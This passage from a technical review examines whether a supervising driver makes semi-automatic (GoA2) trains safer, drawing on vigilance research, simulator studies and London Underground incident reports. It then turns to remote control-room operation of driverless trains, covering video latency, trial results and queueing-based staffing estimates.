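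The whole-system standard is hard to apply before a new kind of train enters service. Serious railway accidents are rare, and the new train has no accident record. Hunter and colleagues point out that the industry tends to judge safety by past events, which doesn't work for a system that has yet to run. A regulator would have to rely on a model, which would need detection rates for both people and machines, including the misses that the simulator dataset leaves out.

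Combining benchmarks seems more defensible than relying on one. The regulator could require the machine to match a competent, alert driver in each important condition, and then require a risk estimate for the whole operation that includes the driver's other work. That would be slow and expensive for a mixed main line. It might be manageable for an isolated freight line or a yard at 40 km/h, since there are fewer conditions to test and the train can stop within a distance that current sensors nearly cover.

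## Whether a supervising driver makes an automatic train safer

A GoA2 driver mostly watches, and could be less alert than a driver who controls the speed by hand but still make the train safer than it would be with an empty cab. Most of the evidence against GoA2 comes from comparisons with manual driving. There is much less evidence on whether an automatic train would be safer without the driver.

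### Why watching can be harder than driving

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that engineers who automate everything they can leave the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the equipment and take over if it fails, and both tasks become harder as the equipment improves.

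Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A train at 200 km/h covers 100 km in that time. Metro drivers deal with doors every few minutes, which breaks up the monotony but gives them a routine they can carry out without thinking.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Someone who has watched a process for years may control it as clumsily as a beginner. Knowledge of how to diagnose faults fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas a GoA2 driver may have a few seconds. Taking over also calls for more skill than normal operation because something has usually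 gone wrong by then.

Good automation can also hide a developing fault. If a train's brakes are weakening, automatic train operation (ATO) may compensate by applying them harder, so the driver notices nothing until the brakes can't be applied any harder.

Part of this argument does not apply to railways. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and automatic train protection (ATP) does roughly that by stopping the train. A GoA2 driver therefore seldom has to intervene when a train is going too fast. The argument applies much more strongly to hazards that ATP does not monitor, and to degraded mode.

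Early results may also make GoA2 look safer than it will be in the long term, because a railway that introduces ATO today starts with drivers who learned to drive by hand. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were similarly relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would not have.

### What drivers did in the simulator

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tested parts of this argument on professional drivers. For *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues had 29 drivers make a simulated journey with high-speed sections under ETCS, at up to 280 km/h, and a rural section under older German train protection, at up to 160 km/h. Everyone drove the rural section by hand. Under ETCS, 14 drove by hand and 15 supervised ATO. The drivers rated their workload from 0 to 200, with 100 marked as their personal ideal.

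The average rating was 96 on the rural section, 75 for manual driving under ETCS and 66 for supervising ATO. The supervising drivers clearly had too little to do, since their average was 1.3 standard deviations below the ideal. But their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the manual drivers under ETCS. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and with groups this small the data are compatible with anything from a 30-point fall under ATO to an 11-point rise.

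The bigger drop came between the rural section and the ETCS section, where a screen in the cab shows the driver's permitted speed and distance. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the sections also differed in speed and everyone rated them in the same sequence. Still, it suggests that drivers can have too little to do even at GoA1.

It is less clear that automation makes drivers sleepier. In *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017) measured 26 drivers' fatigue over two hours, using physiological data and the drivers' own ratings. Fatigue rose over time, but they found no effect of automation. The workload researchers suspect that curiosity about ATO keeps participants more alert than they would be after years in the job. That may well be true, but the same explanation could be given for almost any negative result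 from a short experiment.

Reaction times are more direct evidence of danger. In *Effects of expertise for automatic train operations*, Brandenburger and Jipp (2017) timed 26 drivers' responses to critical events in a simulator. In degraded operation, the drivers reacted more slowly if the speed control had been automatic. Expertise had no significant effect, so the study does not show that experienced drivers cope better.

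*Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation* (Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp, 2019) compared GoA2 with remote supervision from a control room. Each of 32 professional drivers worked at a single grade for two hours and rated their sleepiness before and after. The GoA2 drivers were significantly sleepier than the remote operators, who had a higher workload.

Control-room work can also be too quiet. In *Towards remote supervision and recovery of automated railway systems*, Brandenburger and Naumann (2018) report workload ratings below the ideal in two conditions with different amounts of work. They took this as a sign that remote operators could do other tasks between interventions.

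| Comparison | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 with older protection and GoA1 with ETCS | 29 drivers | Workload rating | Lower under ETCS, but on a different part of the route |
| GoA1 with ETCS and GoA2 | 14 and 15 drivers | Workload rating | No significant difference |
| Manual and automatic driving | 26 drivers | Physiological and self-rated fatigue | No difference found |
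| Manual and automatic speed control | 26 drivers | Reaction time in degraded operation | Slower with automatic control |
| GoA2 and remote supervision | 32 drivers | Self-rated sleepiness | Higher at GoA2 |
| GoA2 and remote supervision | None on a common measure | Response to failures | Advantage of remote supervision not established |

The last row often causes confusion. A figure in Brandenburger's paper for ERA combines observed and hypothesised effects, and it omits performance at GoA3 because no comparable measure existed when he collected the data. His doctoral thesis, *Remote Control of Automation* (2021), nevertheless reports that high grades of automation with remote control benefit performance. Both can be true if the thesis measured remote operators in a way that does not allow a direct comparison with GoA2 drivers. Lower sleepiness among remote operators is therefore an observed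 effect, but the claim that they handle failures better is closer to a hypothesis.

### Lost skills, confused modes and time limits

Two hours in a simulator cannot show how a driver's skill changes over several years, so researchers mostly have to forecast it. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) did this for the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, as part of Europe's Rail. They mapped the present tasks of drivers and on-board staff at GoA1, then worked out how ATO would change them, drawing on work aboard the X52 Regina, a passenger train, and on studies of GoA2 elsewhere. They expect drivers to become supervisors, get more bored and tired, and gradually lose skill. This was a desk study and did not measure drivers using ATO on the line.

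A driver who rarely controls the speed by hand may lose the feel for braking and some knowledge of the route, both of which are needed when ATO is unavailable. But if only a few trains have ATO, drivers trained to use it may spend most of their time driving manually and forget how to work with it.

The skills at risk are still important at GoA2. *The Impact of Railway Automation on Train Driver Tasks and Skills* (Brandenburger and Naumann, 2018) lists job requirements based on 21 sets of ratings. Reaction time and precise control, which a driver gets little chance to practise at GoA2, each scored 5.57, compared with 4.67 for near vision. Dependability scored highest, at 6.43, followed by perseverance and long-distance vision.

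Mode confusion occurs when drivers lose track of which functions the equipment is performing. Suppose ATO has switched off shortly before a lower speed limit and the driver has not noticed. The driver waits for ATO to brake, and ATP eventually brakes hard instead. If ATP does not cover that limit, nothing brakes the train. Tests at the Dutch train operator Nederlandse Spoorwegen (NS) suggested that drivers may also intervene unnecessarily if they cannot tell what ATO is doing.

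A simulator study at NS found serious limits to the attention of drivers supervising ATO. The railway might have to respond by restricting ATO to set periods, but it remains unclear which parts of a journey this restriction should apply to. Dressler and colleagues mention that drivers might need some tool against boredom after ten minutes.

A strict ten-minute limit would be awkward on a main line. A train at 140 km/h covers about 23 km in that time, so on a long run without stops the driver would have to change modes repeatedly. That would keep the driver busier but create more opportunities for mode confusion.

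### Two London trains in 2018

London Underground, which calls its drivers train operators, has used GoA2 for decades. Two events there in 2018 have become standard examples of the dangers of GoA2.

*Passenger trapped and dragged at Notting Hill Gate station, 31 January 2018* (2018), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the more serious accident. A Central line train stopped at an S-shaped platform, where the operator relied on five camera images on one monitor to see the whole train. The doors stayed fully open for about nine seconds. As they closed, they trapped the bag of a 78-year-old passenger who was trying to board.

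The operator tried to start the train at about the moment the doors closed. It did not move, because the door interlock, a circuit that keeps the train still until it registers every door as closed, was not yet complete. Five seconds later the operator tried again, and because the interlock had not detected the bag, the train left, dragging the passenger about 75 metres along the platform and 15 metres into the tunnel. She spent a month in hospital.

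London Underground's rules require the operator to check the whole platform edge before closing the doors, after closing them and before starting. This operator had nearly two decades of experience, good assessments and five commendations. RAIB thinks the operator probably relied on other cues to depart, without consciously taking in what the monitor showed. It also found that the camera view did not help enough, and that operators' training probably put too little emphasis on how to scan the images and what an interlock can miss.

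The accident fits Bainbridge's account of monitoring fairly well, but it is hard to say how much ATO contributed, because similar accidents happen on manually driven trains. RAIB's *Passenger accident at Hayes & Harlington station* (2016) describes how a conventional main-line train dragged a passenger in 2015, and warns that door interlocks may not detect hands, straps or clothing. Drivers who control the speed between stations still repeat the same door routine at each one.

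Seven months later, an operator on the Jubilee line suddenly had too much to do. On 1 September, a train with about 30 passengers stopped at Finchley Road, and some of its doors failed to open. According to RAIB's *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019), after seeing on the monitors that a passenger was standing at a closed door, the operator pressed the open and close buttons repeatedly. Meanwhile, a tone signalled that the train was due to leave in ten seconds.

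After more than a minute, the operator opened the cab door to look along the train. About two seconds later, the operator turned a switch that bypassed the door interlock, then tried the buttons again and started the train. It ran for 56 seconds to West Hampstead with ten doorways open, reaching 62 km/h, but nobody fell out.

Faults elsewhere on the train had overloaded a control system, which probably caused the door problem. RAIB concluded that the sudden increase in workload, fatigue from the operator's sleeping pattern and low blood sugar probably influenced the operator's actions, separately or together. The train also gave no audible warning of the bypass, although London Underground's standards required one. The operator had been trained in door faults that January, but in RAIB's *Train door incident, Finchley Road, Jubilee line, 1 September 2018* (2019), Chief Inspector Simon French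 says the operator had never encountered the situation before.

The supervising driver fairly clearly made the train less safe here, because the interlock would otherwise have held it at the platform. But the bypass exists because interlocks also fail, and without it a faulty one can strand a full train and block the line behind it. The operator of an unattended railway must also decide who may override the interlock and what they have to check first.

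In *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines*, Hunter and McDermid (2022) call the circumstances of the two events identical and attribute both to low blood sugar, monotony and "microsleeps". They also misdate the Jubilee line incident. RAIB's summaries mention low blood sugar only for the Jubilee line and do not mention microsleeps. One operator probably looked without noticing, and the other made a poor decision while busy with a fault. A device that detects sleepiness might not have helped either of them.

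A 2019 derailment on the Bucharest metro is an even weaker example. Dressler and colleagues attribute it to boredom and excessive trust in automation, citing Hunter and McDermid. But Hunter and McDermid report that Romanian investigators attributed it to software that took control of the train's speed in icy weather.

### When the protection itself fails

ATP kept working in both London cases, but it failed in the 2009 collision near Fort Totten in Washington. Track circuits, which detect trains electrically through the rails, had stopped registering a stationary train, so the signalling kept clearing the train behind it to proceed. That train was running automatically. Its operator applied the emergency brake too late to prevent the collision and was among those killed.

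An operator in this position has very little time to react, partly because ATO normally brakes for the train ahead, so there is no cause for alarm until it fails to brake at the usual point. Suppose the train is travelling at 80 km/h, ATO normally slows it at 1 metre per second squared, and the emergency brake achieves 1.3. ATO would start braking about 247 metres before the stopping point, while an emergency stop takes about 190 metres. An operator who waits to see whether ATO will brake therefore has 57 metres, or about two and a half seconds, to realise that it won't and apply the emergency brake. Signalling normally stops a train well short of the one in front, which adds some time, but an operator who has watched ATO brake correctly thousands of times is likely to use some of it waiting.

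A driver controlling the speed by hand would have started braking without first having to realise that anything had failed. But manual driving is only a partial defence, because the cab display would have shown the same false permission to proceed.

Supervising operators can sometimes prevent a collision when protection fails, even though braking at Fort Totten did not. In 2005, track circuits near Rosslyn, on another part of the same network, also failed to detect a train, and operators braked by hand in time to avoid collisions. That incident is much less well known because nobody was hurt. An unattended train with the same signalling fault would probably have crashed on both occasions, and at Fort Totten it would have hit the other train without braking.

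### The accidents that did not happen

The net effect of a supervising driver, compared with an empty cab, is roughly

accidents prevented = H × p − C

Here H is the number of dangerous situations that the equipment misses and a driver could resolve, p is the share that the driver resolves in time, and C is the number of accidents the driver causes. Suppose that in one year H is 40, p is a quarter and C is two. The driver prevents ten accidents and causes two, a net reduction of eight. The railway's accident files, however, contain only the 30 accidents the driver failed to prevent and the two the driver caused, so anyone relying on them alone would conclude that the driver had no safety benefit.

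The same calculation shows that poor vigilance alone does not make GoA2 less safe than a train with no driver. If a driver who controlled the speed by hand would have resolved half of the 40 situations, automation has halved the driver's usefulness as a lookout, and removing the driver would lose the other half. GoA2 is less safe only if C exceeds H × p, as it might on a closed metro with platform doors, where few hazards remain for a driver to spot. Vance Tsuda's claim that hybrid systems are less safe than full automation is therefore more plausible for Honolulu's purpose-built line than for a railway with level crossings.

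Nobody has published a good count of the accidents that GoA2 drivers prevent, though some individual cases are recorded. In the ten months before the Jubilee line incident, the operator involved received two commendations, one for spotting a passenger's clothing in closed doors. That case, which involved the same hazard that the Notting Hill Gate operator had missed, led to no accident or investigation.

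Even a detailed investigation may be unable to establish who stopped a train. About ten seconds after the train left Notting Hill Gate, its recorder logged a passenger alarm, the operator's emergency brake and a partly open door in such quick succession that RAIB could not establish their order. Either the operator or the passengers may have acted first to stop the train. In a November 2024 accident described in RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026), another passenger and a member of platform staff, rather than the operator, pulled the person free.

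A railway could get a better count by checking every emergency brake application at GoA2 against video from the front of the train and the platform. Reviewers would have to judge whether the train would otherwise have hit something and whether ATP would have braked anyway. To estimate p, they would also need to count the hazards that drivers missed but that caused no harm, such as a trespasser who stepped clear in time. Cameras could record many of these, even on trains where software does not yet control the brakes. Comparing accident rates between GoA2 and GoA4 lines would be easier but less informative, because the lines also differ in platform doors, age and crowding.

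### Keeping the driver useful, or skipping GoA2

Hunter and McDermid want to give GoA2 drivers more to do, accepting some extra stress in return for less monotony. They compare this with pilots, who often land by hand although the aircraft could land itself. They think giving drivers more to do may be the cheapest and most effective remedy short of moving to GoA3, but their paper is a preliminary analysis and does not test the idea.

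TRL's *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* found that a technique for counteracting monotony seemed to raise workload and reduce feelings of fatigue. The study is only weak evidence that drivers would respond faster to a hazard, because its training simulator measured reaction times coarsely.

The extra work also has to help the driver supervise the train. Reading messages would keep the driver busy but draw attention away from the track. Brandenburger and Naumann suggest more standardised communication with trackside staff, and closer checks of the technical display while the train is standing at a station. Bainbridge's warning about log-keeping applies here, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

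The case for regular manual driving is stronger. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and Brandenburger and Naumann recommend mandatory periods of manual driving for GoA2 drivers. On the Central line, operators normally drove by hand only at weekends, because manual driving could not support the weekday service of up to 30 trains an hour. A busy metro can therefore use manual driving to maintain drivers' skills at quiet times, but not to keep them alert in the rush hour, when platforms are fullest.

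Ordinary driving also gives little practice with faults, so staff may need more training as equipment becomes more reliable. The Jubilee line operator had to diagnose an unfamiliar problem under time pressure, which years of driving by hand would not have taught. Brandenburger and Naumann recommend frequent simulator sessions on disruptions, and joint debriefings in which drivers analyse anonymised videos or logs. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. For the Jubilee line, one such strategy might be to call the control room before bypassing any safety circuit.

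Alertness monitoring deals with a narrower problem, since a driver who is wide awake can still look straight at a screen and miss a trapped passenger. Many trains already require the driver to respond to a regular prompt, but a tired driver can learn to do so with little thought. Sensors that track the eyes or heartbeat could detect drowsiness earlier, but they would also raise false alarms. If a system checks once a minute during six hours of driving and is wrong 1% of the time, it will raise three or four false alarms per shift. If drivers become dangerously drowsy once in ten shifts, more than 95% of the alarms will be false. The railway also has to decide what to do after a real alarm, since slowing the train will not make the driver less tired.

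Better displays and equipment are less ambitious, but they correct faults that investigators have found. RAIB's recommendations after Notting Hill Gate covered detecting objects in doors, designing the operator's task and equipment, and training. RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Notting Hill Gate station*, a later record of progress, lists the recommendation to improve the camera views as implemented. Stewart's *RAIB Report* (2023), a letter from Britain's rail regulator about the Jubilee line incident, marks three of the four recommendations as closed.

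The same approach can reduce mode confusion. A display could show whether ATO is driving, what it will do next and why it is braking, and an unmistakable sound could mark the moment control returns to the driver. An audible warning on the Jubilee line train would have cost little and might have prompted the operator to check the doors. Door sensors that reliably detect a bag strap would help even more, because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention, and they would also remove one of the reasons for having a driver.

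Naumann and Brandenburger, in *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, would rather avoid the supervising driver's job altogether. They expect GoA2 to bring human problems and only limited gains in capacity, and they favour GoA3 with a remote operator. Their argument is strong for a closed metro that is already due for new signalling and platform doors, and it agrees with RATP Dev's advice to convert such lines directly to full automation.

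A main line cannot skip GoA2 so easily, because no one has yet shown that equipment can replace the driver's lookout at full speed. The realistic alternative is for drivers to keep driving by hand under ETCS until such equipment exists. That would preserve their skill and, judging by the reaction-time experiment, probably their readiness to act. It would not make the job much more engaging, since the drivers who controlled their own speed under ETCS also rated their workload well below the ideal.

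## Moving the driver's work to a control room

Instead of keeping a driver in the cab to supervise, a railway can leave the cab empty and send the hard cases to a remote train operator. This works only if the operator can deal with whatever has stopped the train without directly seeing, hearing or feeling it. *Control centre development for Automatic Train Operations*, a German engineering article, divides the control room's work into supervising a whole fleet and taking direct control of single trains. The staff also have to diagnose faults remotely and clear as many as they can without driving a train.

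### One intervention, step by step

*Automation in Railway* (Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, 2024) describes a control room in which one operator is responsible for all the trains in an area and shares a large wall display of it with the dispatchers. If a GoA4 train stops between two stations because a forward sensor has failed, it sends this operator a request to take over. If the radio has failed too, the request never arrives, and the control room staff may know only that a train has stopped or, as in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, that it has disappeared from the system.

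Dispatchers also expect an answer whenever they call a train, and they send some emergency alerts to every train in a particular place. A remote operator is elsewhere, so the system has to forward the alert. In *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*, Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026) want a responsible person to answer every such call, but their detailed requirements cover only trains that a remote driver is controlling. They don't specify who answers for a GoA4 train that is running normally, when one supervisor may be looking after many others.

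The operator next has to work out where the train is, which way it faces and what is around it. Rappo, Wyss and Napoli (2026) tested this in *Results of remotely controlled shunting* with 24 Swiss drivers, who controlled a locomotive in a Zurich yard from a desk several kilometres away. The drivers completed most tasks. But when the locomotive stood in front of a set of points with the relevant signal behind it, they identified its position correctly in only two thirds of cases. They spotted a drag shoe, a small metal wedge that staff place on the rail to stop vehicles, in about a quarter of cases. A red stop signal sometimes looked white on the monitors.

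A phone call to the traffic controller may not correct an operator's mistake about position. If the operator names the wrong track and another vehicle is standing there, the controller sees an occupied track and confirms the wrong position. The map on the Swiss desk did not help much, because it showed the direction of travel only once the locomotive was moving. Rappo and colleagues recommend a live track plan that also shows which way the camera is pointing.

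Before the train moves, everyone involved has to know who controls it. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch passenger train that accepted a remote driver only if the control centre had proved its identity, the driver had permission, the connection was healthy and no local driver was in charge. A safety driver on board could brake at any time or take control back with a key.

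Recovering a GoA4 train involves more parties, including ATO, a supervisor, a remote driver and perhaps a technician beside the track. Funke and colleagues want ETCS to keep supervising the train while control passes between these parties. ETCS limits how fast and how far the train can move, but it doesn't warn the technician that the remote driver is about to move it. They therefore ask for external lights and sounds on freight locomotives, and a consistent way for people on site to override the system. Mistakes can still happen when authority is clear, as in a control-room error on Rio Tinto's AutoHaul railway.

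The operator then drives by video, which always arrives with a slight delay. In the Dutch trial, the delay from camera lens to screen was usually 150 to 200 milliseconds but occasionally reached 1.2 seconds. At the line's top speed of 125 km/h, a train covers about 7 metres in 200 milliseconds and 42 metres in 1.2 seconds, and the brake command then takes more time to reach the train. The Swiss delay averaged about half a second, which the drivers could manage at up to 30 km/h. Rappo and colleagues stress that the delay has to be steady, because operators can adjust to a constant delay but not to a sudden increase.

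Aramburu, Lopez and Diaz (2024) say in *Towards Railways Remote Driving* that remote driving must be at least as safe as driving from the cab. All three work for CAF, the company that equipped the Dutch train. The Dutch drivers, each on their first day at the remote desk, did not meet that standard. Several reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125, which they said was because they could not feel the train accelerate. The desk also played no sound from the train. Most drivers stopped close to the mark at a station, but a few missed it by more than 20 metres. The average error was only 0.3 metres, probably because stops short of the mark cancelled out stops beyond it. Two drivers had symptoms of mild motion sickness.

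The most serious event came after one driver had completed several good runs. The driver braked slightly for an unusual yellow signal without consciously registering it, then mistook the next signal, which was red, for yellow. The safety driver intervened and the train stopped well short. Braakman and colleagues blame tiredness, expectation, unfamiliar equipment and cameras that made red and yellow hard to tell apart. The driver also admitted to being overconfident, having just been complimented on adapting so well. With nobody on board, only the train protection could have corrected the error.

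If the connection drops, the train has to stop without help from the operator. The Dutch train applied its full service brake after two seconds without contact, in which time a train at 125 km/h travels 69 metres. The Swiss locomotive cut its power after one second and braked if the link had not returned within three seconds. During one Dutch test weekend, a festival with 17,500 visitors overloaded the mobile network near Enschede station and made remote driving impossible. Large crowds also tend to cause door faults and trespassing, so the railway may need the link most when the network is overloaded.

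Funke and colleagues treat automatic braking after a lost connection as one reason a railway can do without a driver on board. This braking protects against speeding and collisions, but a train that needs a remote driver already has a problem, and braking could leave it stuck in a tunnel without a connection.

Handing control back has its own risks, because the operator has to know that ATO has actually taken over. To avoid a related danger, the Dutch designers let the remote driver resume after a lost connection only with the power lever at zero, so that the train would not lurch forward on an old command. In the example of the failed sensor, ATO may be unable to take over again, and the operator then has to drive to a station or depot where local staff can take over.

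### Trials of remote driving as a fallback

The Dutch team deliberately left out faults and emergencies. Its drivers practised ordinary movements with a working train over 92 runs and about 750 km. The runs are good evidence that someone in Utrecht can drive a train more than 100 km away, but they provide little evidence about recovering a train that has failed.

Cogan and Milius (2023), in *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system*, simulated the remote recovery of an automated train at the Technical University of Berlin. In one round, 13 students took over a train that had stopped after a malfunction and drove it about 9 km at 40 km/h, the German speed limit for clearing a disrupted section on sight. The students preferred a commercial driving desk to a joystick and asked for sound from the train.

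A later round involved seven train drivers, 11 signallers or dispatchers, and eight students or members of the university's railway department. They watched a map of the area for two or three minutes until a sensor failed, then confirmed the transfer of control and drove to the next station. Workload averaged 26 out of 100 for the drivers and 38 for the signallers, both below the midpoint of 50. All groups rated their awareness of the situation above 70%. The train drivers were generally the least enthusiastic about the system.

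These results are encouraging, but the study tested an easy case. The researchers left out data transmission, an experimenter switched the modes by hand, and a screen told participants what had failed and what to do about it. Participants also didn't have to take a call after waiting for half a shift. Cogan and Milius expect the workload to be higher in a real control room, where the operator would have more varied tasks.

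French researchers concentrated on maintaining the connection to a real train. The state railway SNCF ran the TC-Rail project with partners including Thales and the French space agency, partly to find a way to recover an autonomous train after an incident. Railway Pro reported the first test, in which a remote driver used cameras on a locomotive to see the track and controlled its acceleration and braking. The data travelled by satellite and a private mobile network. Thales' *Hybrid communications take train remote driving a step forward* describes a run two years later at 70 km/h on a commercial track.

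By then the equipment switched automatically between SNCF's own 4G network, public 4G from several operators and a satellite link, according to Railway International's article of the same title. The satellite link would have helped at Enschede, because a festival crowd wouldn't have overloaded it. Satellite signals don't reach into tunnels, though. A better connection also doesn't fix a narrow field of view or poor depth perception. Cogan and Milius note that earlier TC-Rail work had identified both as difficulties, and the Dutch and Swiss drivers later struggled with them.

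The European migration scenarios of 2026 are plans rather than experiments. The path Funke and colleagues propose starts with trains standing in a depot, then adds movements inside it, empty runs to the platform and along the main line, and finally trains with passengers. They think the first worthwhile step for a passenger operator is to drive trains remotely with nobody on board. They judge the Dutch arrangement unviable because it needed a driver at each end of the link. One reason for the second driver was that the Dutch desk had no connection to the railway's safety radio.

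Freight fits this gradual path less well. On a GoA4 freight train, remote driving is only a fallback, but it has to be ready as soon as GoA4 is, because nobody is on board to clear the line. A long freight train is also hard to drive by video. Its air brake takes time to act along the whole train, and a sudden change of power can overload the couplings, which typically withstand 450 kilonewtons. A remote driver can't feel the wagons bunch and stretch as a driver in the cab can. Funke and colleagues expect that a low speed limit on the way to the next depot will make remote driving somewhat easier.

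### When automation adds to controllers' work

Each intervention also involves the people who already work in the control room. The most detailed evidence about them comes from Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues' (2026) chapter of the *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, on a Dutch simulation of automatic trains that still had drivers on board. The simulation covered the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, including Schiphol Airport station. Each team had one train driver, two traffic controllers (who set routes and talk to drivers) and one network controller (who reschedules or cancels trains over a wider area). Seven teams took part, with 26 participants in all.

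The teams first worked as they do today and then with every train at GoA2. Both times they faced one scenario with several trains running six to ten minutes late and another with a police operation at Schiphol and a points failure elsewhere. After each session they rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

| Role | Delays, today | Delays, GoA2 | Disruption, today | Disruption, GoA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
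| Train driver | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controller | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controller | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The increase was statistically significant for the delays (p = 0.02) but not for the disruption. Average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale between the start and end of the day (p = 0.045). Trust fell more among traffic controllers (3.5 to 3.1) and network controllers (3.7 to 3.1) than among drivers, but the differences between roles were not significant.

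Controllers' workload rose mainly because the new system did not match their procedures. Today, a traffic controller handles a late train locally by changing when the system sets its route, without changing the planned times. ATO drives to the planned times, so someone has to enter new ones, and that task moved to the network controller. The traffic management software could not detect or resolve conflicts between trains, so staff had to do both. The Dutch also plan in minutes, while ATO works in seconds. The controllers concluded that the system was not acceptable for operational use in its current form.

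The figures are rough. Only three drivers rated the delay scenario at GoA2, all the drivers were test drivers, and most of the controllers did not know the area. Technical faults interrupted some runs, so the researchers did not analyse performance. Participants said the GoA2 scenarios were easier because they had already seen them that morning. This probably reduced the measured increase, so the true increase could be larger. Better software and clearer procedures might remove much of the increase.

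The simulation is only indirect evidence about remote operation, but it suggests that a railway should not treat controllers as spare capacity. If a train is 15 minutes late by the time a remote operator recovers it, someone in the control room has to find it a new path.

### How many operators thirty trains need

Remote operation saves labour only if one person can look after several trains. Funke and colleagues expect a supervisor to cover many trains while ATO is driving, but a remote driver to control only one at a time. The number of staff needed therefore depends on how often trains need a remote driver and for how long each time.

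For example, if 30 trains each need help once in ten hours, for an average of 20 minutes, they make three calls an hour and create an hour of work every hour. A single operator would fall further and further behind. Two operators would each be busy half the time on average, but calls arrive at uneven intervals, so both could be busy when another comes in.

Suppose that calls arrive at random and that the time each one takes varies randomly, following an exponential distribution. With two operators, the share of calls that have to wait is

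P = a² / (2 + a)

where a is the number of hours of work that arrive in each hour. Here a is 1, so a third of calls wait. The mean wait over all calls, in hours, is

W = P / (2m − n)

where m is the number of calls that one operator can handle in an hour and n is the number that arrive. Both are 3 here, so the mean wait is one ninth of an hour, or about 7 minutes. The calls that do have to wait take 20 minutes on average to reach an operator. On a line with a train every three minutes, several more trains would be standing behind the first by then.

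| Operators | Average call | Share of time busy | Calls that wait | Mean wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 minutes | 50% | 33% | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 33% | 9% | 1 minute |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 75% | 64% | 39 minutes |

A third operator nearly eliminates the waiting. With only two, the mean wait rises more than fivefold if calls lengthen from 20 minutes to 30, even though the operators still have a quarter of their time free. A railway that plans its staffing around average workload would miss this increase.

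The calculation also assumes that trains fail independently. If a faulty software update or heavy snow on the cameras stops all 30 at once, there are 600 minutes of work to do. Two operators need five hours to finish it, and the last trains wait 4 hours and 40 minutes before anyone starts on them. Ten operators would still need an hour. If the shared failure is in the radio network, adding operators won't help, because none of them can communicate with the trains.

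A railway therefore has to plan for shared failures separately. It can use several independent radio links, as TC-Rail did, and install new software on a few trains first. It can also keep enough mobile staff nearby to reach the trains that matter most, such as those in tunnels. A business case is most likely to quote the ratio of trains to operators, which does not reflect any of these measures.

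### Judgement, or watching from further away

Keeping waits short requires operators with spare time, and the railway has to decide how they use it. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich warn that operators who watch passively until something fails face much the same monotony as GoA2 drivers, unlike the busier, less sleepy remote operators in the German simulator. Cogan and Milius rule out having an operator continuously monitor a single train and have the system call the operator instead.

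Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich suggest giving operators some of the dispatcher's tasks, or some driving when there is no disruption. Several Swiss drivers wanted to alternate between days at the desk and days on a locomotive, which would also maintain the feel for braking that they can't learn at a remote desk. Sharing the dispatcher's work is riskier because it peaks during disruption, when trains are also most likely to need the operator. The operator could have too little to do for hours and then have two urgent jobs at once.

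Bainbridge's irony also applies in the control room, because more reliable trains give operators less practice. In the staffing example, each operator handles a call about every 40 minutes. If the trains improve until each needs help only once in 1,000 hours, the whole fleet needs help once every 33 hours, and each of two operators on duty gets a call about every eight shifts. To keep operators in practice, the railway would then have to rely on simulators or combine control rooms so that each operator covers more trains.

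Having a person decide is useful only if that person can learn something the equipment has missed and is free to act on it. An operator who sees cows beside the track can wait until they have moved well away, even if the software classifies the line as clear. An operator who has only the same blurred image as the software, and a queue of other trains waiting, will probably learn to press "continue". The Swiss drivers proposed putting several desks in one room so that an operator who was unsure could ask a colleague, which a driver alone in a cab cannot do.

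### Work that stays at the train

During the Dutch tests of remote uncoupling, a coupling developed a mechanical fault, and the safety driver had to fix it on the spot. Braakman and colleagues point out that nobody would be there to do this on an empty train, or to clean the cameras as dirt builds up, though wipers might solve the camera problem. Under the first step that Funke and colleagues propose, local staff would still prepare trains and couple them. Europe's Rail's *Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) warns that remote driving may require extra staff or new investment in yards with hand-operated points.

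A remote operator can speak to passengers over an intercom but can't free a jammed door, treat an injury or lead people along a dark track. At GoA3, an attendant can do these things and might also move the train. *ARTE* (Bekehermes, Arslan and Naumann) reports tests of a German diesel train that people could drive with a tablet on lines without ETCS. The German Aerospace Center is considering a "train attendant plus", who would use such a tablet on board after a fault, with a remote operator's help. The attendant would stay with the train but would not have to sit in the cab and watch the track.

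A GoA4 railway has to send someone instead, which Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich expect to cause considerable delays unless technical staff are close by. A control-room operator can also be occupied while the technician travels to the train. If nine calls in ten take 20 minutes but the tenth takes two hours because of that journey, the average call lasts 30 minutes. At that average, the mean wait in the table is 39 minutes, and the actual wait would probably be longer because the calls vary so much in length.

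## Who is responsible when a driverless train goes wrong

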